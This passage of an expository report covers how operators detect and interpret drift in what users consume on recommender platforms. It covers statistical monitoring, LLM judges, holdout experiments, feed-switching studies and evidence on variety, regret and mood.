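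Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for a harmful shift, which they define as one that raises a chosen loss by more than a stated tolerance. They calculate an upper limit for the average loss in the reference data and a lower limit for the average loss since deployment, which must stay valid at every check. They raise an alert when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance. They tested this on a model that recognizes handwritten digits, using images that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn across them or had the digit moved to one side. Only moving the digit consistently raised the model's error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percent, although it looks like the mildest change to a person.

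Their losses are prediction errors, which would not reveal a feed that narrows while predictions remain accurate. To detect drift in consumption with this method, an operator has to choose a different loss, such as whether a viewer regrets watching something or whether a sensitive topic takes up more than 20 percent of someone's feed. The operator has to base that choice on a judgement about harm, because the statistical method does not determine which loss to use.

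The running average in this method can also delay an alert. Suppose 10 percent of surveyed viewings are regretted at first, the figure jumps to 20 percent, and the tolerance is 4 percentage points. Ignoring sampling error, if the jump follows 30 normal days, the average since the start passes 14 percent after 20 more days. If it follows 300 normal days, this takes 200 more days. To reduce the delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alert when any of them does. This gives a weaker guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 1 percent chance of ever raising one, the average time to the first is at least 100 steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method for detecting harmful shifts, with shorter delays for more harmful ones.

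Both methods require the true loss, but few viewers answer the surveys that measure it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements a few human labels with many from a model. Suppose a model estimates that viewers regretted 12 percent of 1,500 viewings. For another 100 viewings, viewers report regretting 15 percent, while the model estimates 11 percent. The model's estimates are therefore about 4 points too low, and the corrected estimate for the 1,500 viewings is 16 percent. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, but a better model makes it more precise.

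In a test on a question-answering system, the error exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The method combining human and model labels raised an alert at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. Replacing the weakest labelling model with the strongest shortened the time to an alert from about 528 steps to 461. These gains are modest, and the default settings allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25 percent, which is far too high for an operator who monitors many groups. But relying on model labels alone can be worse. In a test with increasingly noisy images, a method that did so raised no alert during the period studied.

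### Common causes of missed and false alerts

A rolling reference can hide slow drift. If the effective number of topics falls by 1 percent a week, a monitor that compares each week with the one before sees only a 1 percent change, even though variety falls by 41 percent over a year. A reference that grows as new data arrive has a similar weakness, because observations from after the change enter it and gradually make later ones look normal. Keeping a fixed reference period alongside any rolling one, and replacing it only by an explicit decision, remedies this. The fixed reference also has to be large, because Kuang and Xia prove that with a fixed reference sample of limited size, no test that works for every distribution can exceed a certain probability of detecting a given change, however long it runs.

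A fixed reference period makes seasonal changes look like drift, so the operator should compare December with the previous December instead of November, and Saturdays only with Saturdays. Festivals such as Easter and Ramadan move from year to year, so the operator should match dates by event where possible. One earlier year is still weak evidence of what is normal.

Large samples create the opposite problem to small ones, since trivial changes become statistically significant. This matters for streaming services, which may record more than 100,000 plays in a minute. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the male share of a bank's 100,000 customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15 percent, so the bank would conclude that its customers had changed.

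The remedy is to require a minimum size of change as well as statistical significance. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size calculated by dividing the change in each category by the standard deviation expected for a single observation, then averaging the results with more weight on larger categories. They suggest treating values above 0.1 as important. The bank's change scores 0.01. The change from 40/30/20/10 to 50/28/15/7 scores 0.13 and would trigger an alert, although its PSI is only 0.049. The 0.1 threshold comes from simulated credit data, so a streaming service would do better to set its own in units it can interpret, such as a 5 percent fall in the effective number of topics.

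Testing many groups multiplies false alarms. An operator who splits users by country, age and device may have 1,000 groups, of which about 50 will cross a 5 percent significance level by chance. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5 percent by 1,000 and raises an alert only when a group's p-value is below 0.00005. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00005, the second with 0.0001, and so on, adding 0.00005 each time. It then raises alerts for all groups up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. If the smallest five p-values are 0.00001, 0.00004, 0.00012, 0.00019 and 0.004, and no later value is below its threshold, Bonferroni gives two alerts and Benjamini-Hochberg gives four. Under its usual assumptions, Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alerts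 among all alerts below 5 percent. With betting tests, the equivalent of Bonferroni is to raise the gambler's target from 20 units to 20,000.

Plays by the same user are also correlated, so a million plays contain much less information than a million independent ones. Suppose 10,000 users each play 100 songs, and the correlation between two plays by the same user is 0.2. The variance of a topic's share is then 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 times larger than it would be if the plays were independent, and the million plays contain about as much information as 48,000 independent ones. A change that appears to be three standard errors when plays are treated as independent is actually less than one. To avoid this error, the operator can calculate one figure per user and treat users, rather than plays, as the observations. The operator can then estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling users, keeping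 each user's plays together.

Correlation between days is harder to remove, since a popular series can affect viewing for weeks. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied a betting test that monitored a forecasting system and adjusted it whenever the test raised an alert. On artificial data without correlation, at most one of 60 runs raised a false alarm. On real data such as weather and traffic, all 135 runs raised alerts, whereas the test's guarantee would have allowed about seven false alarms. The real data may have contained real changes, but Han and Qu also ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, and all 60 runs raised alerts. The system's adjustments influenced the scores the test was checking. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines the same weakness in systems that learn while a test monitors them, a category that includes recommenders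 that retrain on their users' reactions.

Two other detectors also raised alerts in all 135 runs on the real data, so replacing the test would not have helped. Han and Qu recommend running the complete monitor on data without a change and reporting how often it raises an alert. A recommender's operator can do this by randomly dividing users who receive the same recommendations into two groups and comparing them. That check covers differences between groups but not false alarms caused by time, so the operator can also run the monitor on past months in which a careful review found no lasting change. Han and Qu's results are also a reason to have a person review an alert before anything changes. In one case, the automatic response made the system's error about twelve times as large as it would have been without the response.

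### When the labelling model changes

Relabeling videos can look like drift even if the list of topics stays the same. Suppose a new version of a classifier moves a quarter of the videos in the third topic to the first. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent become 45, 30, 15 and 10, and the effective number falls from 3.60 to 3.44, an apparent drop of more than 4 percent.

*MOSS*, the system that the American retailer Target uses to check product recommendations, has this problem because its judge is OpenAI's o3, accessed through an internal service, and the model behind that service could change without notice. Every four hours, the judge scores a sample of recommendations from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or less raises an alert. Small changes can have large effects. When Target's researchers rewrote the instructions to suit o3 and gave them to GPT-5, GPT-5's ability to separate bad recommendations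 from good ones fell from 0.84 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

The researchers therefore added two checks on the scores themselves, run separately for each type of recommendation. The first detects abrupt changes by comparing the latest run with the previous seven days. It issues a warning if the average score falls by 1.5 points or the share of low-scoring recommendations rises by 15 percentage points. A 2-point rise in the average also triggers an alert, because a sudden improvement is more likely to be a fault in the data. The second check detects gradual changes by comparing the last seven days with the last 30. It issues a warning if the average falls by 1 point or the low-scoring share rises by 10 percentage points.

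Both baselines move forward over time, so MOSS can still miss a slow decline. If the average score falls steadily by 2 points a month, the seven-day average is only about 0.8 points below the 30-day average, because the midpoints of the two windows are about 11.5 days apart. That difference is too small to trigger a warning. The score could fall from 5.5 to 3.5 in a month without triggering either check on average scores, although the check on low scores might detect it. The researchers set the thresholds by judgement and have not yet measured how quickly the checks detect a change or how often they raise false alarms.

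Even a correct alert from these checks does not show whether the recommendations or the judge changed. To find out, *MOSS* suggests also having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples. Any change in those scores means the judge has changed. If they hold steady while production scores fall, the recommendations are a more likely cause. A consumption monitor can do the same by keeping a sample of items from the reference period and relabelling it with each new version of the classifier.

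A fixed set becomes less useful as the catalogue changes, because a classifier may still label old videos correctly but fail on new slang or a new genre. Netflix addresses this with fresh human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes language models used as judges to check the short texts explaining why Netflix recommends a title. Each week, people relabel about 300 of these texts, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people rate each text, and the majority decides the correct label. The researchers then measure how well the judge and each human rater agree with the majority. An alert follows if the judge's agreement is more than two standard deviations below the human average, either on the whole sample or on new titles alone.

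This threshold adjusts to the difficulty of the sample. If three raters score 95, 90 and 85 percent, the judge needs at least 80 percent. If they score 95, 85 and 75 percent on a harder sample, the judge needs only 65 percent. Careless raters would also lower the threshold, so Netflix needs to monitor how well the raters agree with one another. During a five-week test on tens of millions of members, the judge never fell below the threshold. The weekly reviews still found problems that were not visible in the agreement figures, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings. Kong and colleagues responded to recurring problems by revising the labelling guidelines, which changed the standard for both the human raters and the judge.

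## Separating the recommender's effect from other causes

An alert shows the operator that consumption has changed, but not why. The recommender is one of at least six possible causes, and several can act together.

| Possible cause | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| News or season | An election fills feeds with politics | Users on an older recommender change just as much |
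| Catalogue | A licence for 500 films expires | The change disappears if the operator counts only titles available in both periods |
| New kinds of users | The service opens in another country | People who used the service in both periods have not changed |
| Logging | An app update starts counting previews as plays | The change begins on the day of the update, and only in the updated app |
| Users' own tastes | Many users take up running | Searches change before recommendations do |
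| Recommender | The company raises the weight on replies | Exposure changes first, and users on an older recommender are unaffected |

None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. For instance, people's searches may change because of something they discovered through earlier recommendations. But some causes, such as changes to logging or the catalogue, are easy to rule out because the operator can check them within hours.

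### Changes in who uses the service

Average diversity can fall even if everyone's consumption becomes more varied. For example, if a video service opens in a second country where people watch fewer topics, the new users can lower the average.

| | Share of users before | Share of users after | Effective topics before | Effective topics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 80% | 50% | 6.0 | 6.2 |
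| New country | 20% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| All users | 100% | 100% | 5.4 | 4.8 |

To separate the two effects, let w be a group's share of users and d its average diversity, with 0 for the reference period and 1 for the current one. Summed over the groups, the change in the overall average is

Σ (w₁ − w₀) × (d₀ + d₁)/2 + Σ (d₁ − d₀) × (w₀ + w₁)/2

The first sum, −0.3 × 6.1 + 0.3 × 3.2 = −0.87, is the effect of the changed mix of users. The second, 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = +0.27, is the effect of changes within the groups. Together they give the observed fall of 0.6 topics, all of which comes from the new country's larger share.

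People also join and leave within each group, so the second sum doesn't yet isolate changes in the same people. For that, the operator has to follow individuals. Let S be the average diversity of those who used the service in both periods. Let J be the average for people who have joined since the reference period, who make up a share j of current users, and L the average for people who have left, who made up a share l of the earlier ones. The change in the overall average is then

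(S₁ − S₀) + j(J − S₁) − l(L − S₀)

If 90 of 100 users watch six topics each and the other ten watch two, the average is 5.6 topics per user. When those ten leave and the rest keep watching six, the average rises to 6. The first term is zero because it measures change among the users who stayed.

A change in the mix of users doesn't rule out an effect of the recommender, which may have driven some of them away, as in the model by Shashidhar and colleagues in which niche users gradually leave. Even when the same users change what they consume, the recommender may not be the cause, because events such as elections and holidays can also affect consumption.

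The same difficulty arises with plays. In the Netflix experiment described earlier, Aridor and colleagues found that people with the improved recommender finished 1.3 percent more titles, but the share of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly. People tend to like each additional title they try a little less, so extra plays can lower this share even if their other choices are as good as before. Aridor and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing the first title each person played, then the second, and so on, but they still could not tell whether the newly chosen titles suited people better or worse.

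### Holdouts and their contamination

A holdout helps rule out news, seasons and catalogue changes as causes of drift. The operator keeps a random group of users on an older recommender while everyone else gets the new one. Both groups live through the same events and choose from the same titles, so a difference between them must come from the recommender or from chance.

Netflix periodically runs such tests on a small fraction of its members. Aridor and colleagues could not use popularity before the 60-day test to classify titles as popular or obscure, because too many titles entered and left during the test. They instead used plays by both groups during the test, which would not have been possible in a simple before-and-after comparison. The improved recommender lowered the HHI by 5.7 percent for recommendations and 1.2 percent for plays, and raised viewing time by 0.37 percent. Exposure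 changed more than consumption and in the same direction, as one would expect if the recommender was the cause.

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* found a similar pattern on a news site. Personalisation changed which sections were most popular among both the articles readers saw and those they clicked. Clicks became slightly more varied, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of clicks was at most 0.03.

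Holdouts can also mislead, because the two groups are rarely separate. Suppose people would consume five effective topics if everyone had the old recommender and four if everyone had the new one. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the difference between these two full rollouts the global treatment effect, here a loss of one topic. Now suppose the company puts 1 percent of users in a holdout and retrains both recommenders on everyone's data. The old recommender then learns almost entirely from people using the new one. It may start to favour the same topics, so that its users consume 4.3 effective topics instead of five and the measured loss is only 0.3. The company could stop retraining the old recommender, but that recommender would then have no data on new titles, and the test would partly measure the effect of its being out of date.

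Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this distortion symbiosis bias. They looked for it in a test that assigned whole countries to either the old or the new version of a large commercial recommender. The new version promoted recently published content. Among countries that kept the old version, those whose viewing had overlapped more with countries using the new version engaged more with recent content. This suggests that data from the new version had influenced the old version's recommendations. However, countries with similar viewing may also follow similar trends, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence is not fully rigorous.

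Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, sharing data made a recommender look almost ten times as successful at getting people to consume items as it would have been alone. They tested three remedies, all of which reduced the bias:

- Each recommender trains only on data from its own users. It then has less data than it would after a full rollout, which is a particular problem for a small holdout.
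- The company assigns whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, to the same version. The clusters still overlap, and the results are less precise.
- The company divides the catalogue as well as the users, and each group sees only its own part. Both recommenders then have fewer items to choose from, and in a test of diversity this also limits how varied consumption can be.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the shared data but weighting it. A model estimates the probability that each record came from each group, and each recommender gives less weight to records that its own group was unlikely to produce. Brennan and colleagues warn that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

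The new recommender can still affect users in the holdout even when the two groups' data are kept separate. If it turns a series into a hit, users in the holdout will hear about it from friends and search for it. Creators will also make more of whatever the new recommender promotes, which changes what both groups can choose from. These effects make the groups more alike, so a holdout will often understate how far a recommender has changed consumption.

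An operator can avoid mixing the groups by putting all users on one recommender for a while and then on the other. But the first period can affect the second, as an experiment by Luo and colleagues illustrates. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the short-video platform they studied promoted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 percent among the users selected for it, and their total use rose by 2.18 percent. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which had learned from the campaign that some users liked celebrity videos and kept showing those users more of them. An operator who used the following weeks as a baseline would have underestimated the campaign's effect.

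### Organic and programmed consumption

An operator without a holdout might compare what people sought out with what the recommender selected for them. If consumption has narrowed only among the recommended items, the recommender seems the likelier cause.

People would have consumed some of the recommended items anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. Without the recommendation, this shopper might well have searched for a hat. Earlier studies simply counted such clicks, so their estimate that recommenders account for about 10 to 30 percent of activity on shopping sites is probably too high.

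About 80 percent of viewing on Netflix comes from recommendations, but in the model by Zielnicki and colleagues, replacing them with random ones would reduce engagement by only 16 percent. Random recommendations still draw attention to titles, so the loss from having none could be larger. The model separates three reasons why people watch what Netflix recommends. They may have been likely to watch it anyway, the recommendation may have made them notice it, or Netflix may have shown the recommendation to people it was especially likely to sway. The effect of this targeting was seven times as large as the effect of making people notice a title.

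The recommender can affect organic consumption too. In the Spotify podcast experiment, the personalised shelf also changed what people searched for. So if organic and programmed consumption narrow together, users' tastes may have changed on their own, or the recommender may have changed them.

### Estimating preference shifts from logs

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for a company to estimate, before releasing a recommender, how it would change users' preferences. The method represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and an item as another list, x. The item's value to the user, u·x, is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Because logs record choices and not preferences, the method has to assume a formula linking the two, in which users are more likely to choose items they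 value more.

The method has three steps.

1. Train a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and the training adjusts it until those preferences predict the next choice well.
2. Let the new recommender offer items to a simulated copy of the user, and use the estimated preferences to simulate a choice.
3. Add that choice to the user's history, estimate the preferences again, and repeat.

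The result is a forecast of how the user's preferences would develop. To judge it, Carroll and colleagues need a standard of comparison, and they use the preferences the same person would develop with a recommender that picks items at random. They call these changes "natural preference shifts". The departure from them is the sum, over all the items x that the user chooses, of

x·u − x·u(natural)

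Suppose someone watches ten gambling videos. Each is worth 0.8 under their current preferences, but would be worth 0.2 under the preferences they would have had after a random feed. Engagement is 8 and the departure is 8 − 2 = 6. If a different recommender had shown this person ten cooking videos, each worth 0.6 under both sets of preferences, engagement would have been 6 and the departure zero.

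Carroll and colleagues then train recommenders to maximise a sum of engagement under the user's actual, natural and starting preferences. If we leave out the starting preferences, the gambling videos score 8 + 2 = 10 and the cooking videos score 6 + 6 = 12, so the recommender would choose cooking even though it produces less engagement.

They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were by each of the three standards.

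| Recommender trained for | Actual preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with the two added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement achieved the highest engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. By the end, it was showing them things they would not have valued at all before their preferences changed. The added terms largely prevented this, but engagement was 30 percent lower. Training the recommender on users simulated by the neural network produced nearly as good results. The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a total score of 8.91 for the recommender trained only for long-term engagement, when the true total was 6.33, although it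 still ranked the recommenders correctly.

These simulated users had simple preferences, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender would perform better if it changed those preferences. With real people, an operator can check whether the network predicts their choices, but not whether it has inferred their preferences correctly.

### Whether a random feed is a neutral baseline

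Carroll and colleagues' ideal of natural change is how a person's interests would change if they could see everything on offer and decide freely what to become interested in. A random feed removes the recommender's influence, but it doesn't give people that freedom. It also reflects whatever creators upload. If a third of new videos are about gambling, a third of a random feed will be too, and any taste for gambling that viewers develop will count as natural.

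In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) reports an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users. For a month, two million randomly chosen users received random posts, while six million others kept the personalised feed. Kalra measured how many "toxic" posts users in each group saw, meaning political posts that a classifier rated as abusive. Many of these posts were aimed at India's Muslim minority.

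On average, the random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people saw by 27 percent, but the effect depended on how many they had seen before. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, those with the personalised feed saw 38 in the month, and the random feed cut this by 49 percent. Among those who had previously seen the fewest, the random feed raised the number from 10 to 13, because personalisation had been keeping toxic posts away from people who didn't want them.

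People also spent 35 percent less time on the platform with the random feed, and those who had seen the most toxic posts before cut back most. A comparison of only the remaining users is therefore affected by who left. Kalra calculated narrow bounds on how far this could have distorted the results. The experiment covered 1 percent of users, too few to change what creators made, so it can't show what would happen if every user got the random feed.

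A random feed is therefore useful for measuring how much personalisation contributes, but it is a poor standard for how people ought to develop. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they treat a large departure from the benchmark as a reason to investigate. After an alert, an operator usually wants to know whether a recent update caused the change. For that narrower question, the previous version of the recommender is a better baseline than a random feed.

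### Automated accounts that follow only recommendations

Outside researchers can't create a holdout, but they can compare a real person's viewing with what the recommender would have chosen for that person. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) did this with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. The study selected 125 viewing histories, most of which included far-right content. Only about 1 percent of all the histories contained large amounts of it.

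For each real person's watch history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube would treat them as the same person. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

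The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that partisan viewing mostly reflected people's own preferences and that YouTube's recommender, if anything, moderated it.

In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a moderate one. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 moderate videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. The homepage took longer to adjust when accounts had first watched 120 videos from the far-right history.

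The real people had also been using YouTube's recommendations. YouTube had suggested some of the videos they watched, and years of earlier suggestions may have influenced their tastes. The experiment therefore compares a mixture of choice and recommendation with recommendation alone, and it can't show what these people would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. The automated accounts also can't acquire a taste for what they watch. They compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the results apply only to desktop viewing after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. But the same method would work for detecting narrowing if researchers calculated the diversity of each account's viewing instead of its partisanship.

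### Experiments that switch people's feeds

Randomly assigning real people to different feeds avoids many of these problems. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

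A later experiment on X suggests a reason. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Before the experiment, 76 percent used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

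| | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | No significant change |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 SD | No significant change |

News organisations wrote about 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed but 11 percent in the algorithmic one, which had more posts from entertainers and political activists. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow some of the conservative activists they saw there. The share of conservative accounts was then 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts they found through it, which may be why turning it off changed so little.

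If a holdout consists of existing users who were moved off a recommender, the comparison will miss part of the recommender's effect because its past influence on those users persists. A holdout of new users who have never had the recommender would avoid this problem, but they may not resemble established users.

Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default algorithmic feed, and they may react differently to what they see. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics without changing the result, but they can't rule out differences in personality. Only about 85 percent of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, so the full effect of each feed may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

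Gauthier and colleagues did not report how varied each person's consumption was. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) mathematically models a similar switch to a chronological feed. In the model, engagement falls on average but is spread more evenly over the accounts a user already follows, because the algorithm no longer favours accounts that similar users like. The model assumes that without the algorithm people see only accounts they have retweeted before, so it can't show whether they would also miss out on new ones.

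Other experiments keep the platform's algorithm and change one thing about its results. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for about a week, with 1,256 participants in the published study. Seeing more of these posts made people feel colder towards the opposing party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer. Because only the position of one kind of post changed, the researchers could attribute the effect to those posts, which is impossible when a whole feed is replaced.

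Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the alternatives that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

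The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. It also left everyone else's feed unchanged, so Stray and colleagues could not measure whether creators would adapt what they post, or people would share different things, if a platform changed its ranking for all users.

Researchers can run similar tests on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed for others to use. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, for academic papers, whose builders can randomly assign users to different algorithms without Bluesky's help. They still have to attract users, and if the groups share training data, one group's behavior can affect what another group is shown.

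## What a change in consumption shows about harm, and how to respond

An operator that has traced a fall in diversity to its recommender still doesn't know whether anyone is worse off. Suppose two people who used to divide their viewing equally among four topics now each spend 70 percent of it on one. One has taken up the guitar and watches lessons, while the other watches videos about loneliness late at night. A diversity score doesn't distinguish between them, so the operator needs other evidence.

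### When narrowing is welcome

Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, point out that a feed can be narrow because the user deliberately specialises. They consider narrowing important when it persists, when users don't readily notice it and when it is hard to reverse. They would compare the feed with the person's own earlier viewing, and examine separately whether the narrowing interferes with the person's life. This is a research proposal, and one of its hardest tests would be whether a narrowing feed predicts later loss of control among people who started with the same symptoms and hours of use.

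The table shows what an operator might find if it looked more closely at the two viewers.

| Evidence | Guitar student | Lonely viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Looks for lessons and saves them | Rarely searches and watches what the feed supplies |
| Session length | Stops at about the planned time | Watches much longer than intended |
| Survey the next day | Glad to have watched | Wishes they had watched less |
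| "Not interested" button | Rarely presses it on guitar videos | Presses it, but the topic returns |
| Other topics in the feed | Still chooses guitar | Takes up some of them |

None of this evidence is decisive. People in distress may search for distressing videos. Many users never find the "Not interested" button, so not pressing it doesn't mean they approve. Rates are more useful than totals. Someone who presses the button on 12 of 100 loneliness videos and 2 of 100 other videos probably wants fewer loneliness videos, even though they didn't press it on most of them.

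Surveys measure regret more directly, but they need many answers. If 10 percent of ordinary users regret their viewing and 15 percent of those with narrower feeds do, the operator needs about 680 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The operator also has to repeat the survey without tiring people. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that emails personalised news. POPROX asks readers a few questions a week and rotates the topics over five weeks. If everyone gets the same questions in the same week, a decline in satisfaction could go unmeasured for nearly five weeks. An operator could avoid that delay by dividing users into five groups that start the cycle at different points.

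### Variety and return visits

Some of the best evidence on the effects of varied consumption concerns whether people come back. On Spotify, subscribers with broader listening were less likely to leave, but that was only a correlation. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) at Google went further and trained a live recommender to increase variety on a platform with billions of users.

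The researchers followed two million infrequent visitors for 20 weeks, and only 2.3 percent became frequent visitors. In a longer set of records, the median time to make that change was 14 weeks, far longer than most experiments run. They therefore looked for a surrogate, an earlier sign that could stand in for the eventual outcome.

As people became frequent visitors, they consumed more topics and their entropy rose, but their consumption became less even across those topics. Wang and colleagues measured evenness by subtracting the logarithm of the number of topics from the entropy, which gives zero for a perfectly even spread and a negative number otherwise. Suppose someone goes from splitting their consumption equally between two topics to consuming five, with 60 percent on one and 10 percent on each of the others. The effective number of topics rises from 2 to 3.4, while the evenness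 score falls from 0 to −0.38. A monitor that tracked only evenness would raise an alert about this person even though their range had grown.

People also developed clearer favourites. The share of topics that they consumed repeatedly rose from 15.3 to 46.9 percent. Part of this rise comes from higher consumption alone, because a topic counted as a favourite once it passed a fixed number of items, and people who consume more will pass that number more often. Still, people can grow more attached to a few topics as they use a service more.

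The researchers then tried to predict who would become a frequent visitor from behaviour in the first four weeks. Their model scored 0.69 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and between 0.57 and 0.63 when they compared only people who had consumed similar amounts at the start. Entropy was among the most useful predictors in most of these groups, and Wang and colleagues argue that a predictor that stays useful across different groups is more likely to be a cause. But an unrecorded influence, such as how much free time people have, could produce the same pattern.

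The live experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied the reward for each item a user consumed by

exp(5 × change in the user's entropy)

The change is the difference in the entropy of the user's last two weeks of consumption with and without the new item. The listener from earlier played seven rock songs, two blues songs and a chant. If the next play were a jazz song, entropy would rise by 0.23 and the recommender would receive 3.2 times the normal reward. Another rock song would lower entropy by 0.04 and reduce the reward to 0.81 times the normal amount. The recommender would receive no reward for an item the user ignored, however unusual it was.

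With this reward, users consumed more topics. A measure of their overall enjoyment rose, as did an indicator of how often they would visit in the long run, and the gains grew during the test. Because this was a randomised comparison, the new reward must have caused the gains. Variety may not be the only reason, since the reward also changed which items people saw. More visits also don't show that people were better off, because in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people keep visiting while the benefit to them falls.

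*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) reports a similar live experiment with a recommender that diversified its suggestions by intent, or what the user might have come to do. Users consumed more topics and returned more often to creators they had just discovered. The return visits suggest that users welcomed these discoveries, whereas a single click on something new may only reflect curiosity. The recommender also improved a broader measure of long-term experience that combined time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality.

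### Negative content and mood

For the lonely viewer, the subject and tone of the videos may matter more than their variety. *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) reports four studies of tone with 1,145 participants. In the first two, 734 people browsed the web freely and submitted their browsing histories, and software scored how negative the text of each page was. People who read more negative pages reported worse mental health. The correlations were 0.13 and 0.14, so tone accounted for less than 2 percent of the differences in mental health between people, which is too little for an operator to identify who is unwell.

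These two studies could not show whether negative pages worsen mood or low mood leads people to negative pages. In the third study, 102 people read either two very negative pages or two neutral ones, assigned at random. Those who read the negative pages felt worse afterwards (standardised effect −0.50). Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and the group that had read negative pages chose pages that scored about 30 percent higher for negativity.

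Kelly and Sharot conclude that mood and browsing influence each other. The effect of the pages on mood is well supported, at least over a few minutes. The effect of mood on later browsing is less certain, because people who had just read about something disturbing may have looked for more information about it. The experiment also did not measure whether repeated exposure damages mental health over months.

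In the fourth study, some participants saw labels next to search results showing whether a page tended to make people feel better or worse. They chose fewer negative pages than people without labels. In a follow-up with 200 people, moods were better after people read more positive pages, but everyone saw the labels and chose their own pages, so the follow-up doesn't show whether the labels improved mood. Kelly and Sharot caution against choosing pages by tone alone, since a page on smoking and cancer may be unpleasant to read but save a life.

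These studies concern pages that people mostly chose for themselves, not a recommended feed. Kelly and Sharot suggest that a recommender trained on past behaviour might strengthen the cycle, but they didn't test this. A monitor should record the tone of what people consume separately from its variety.

### A six-month test of well-being

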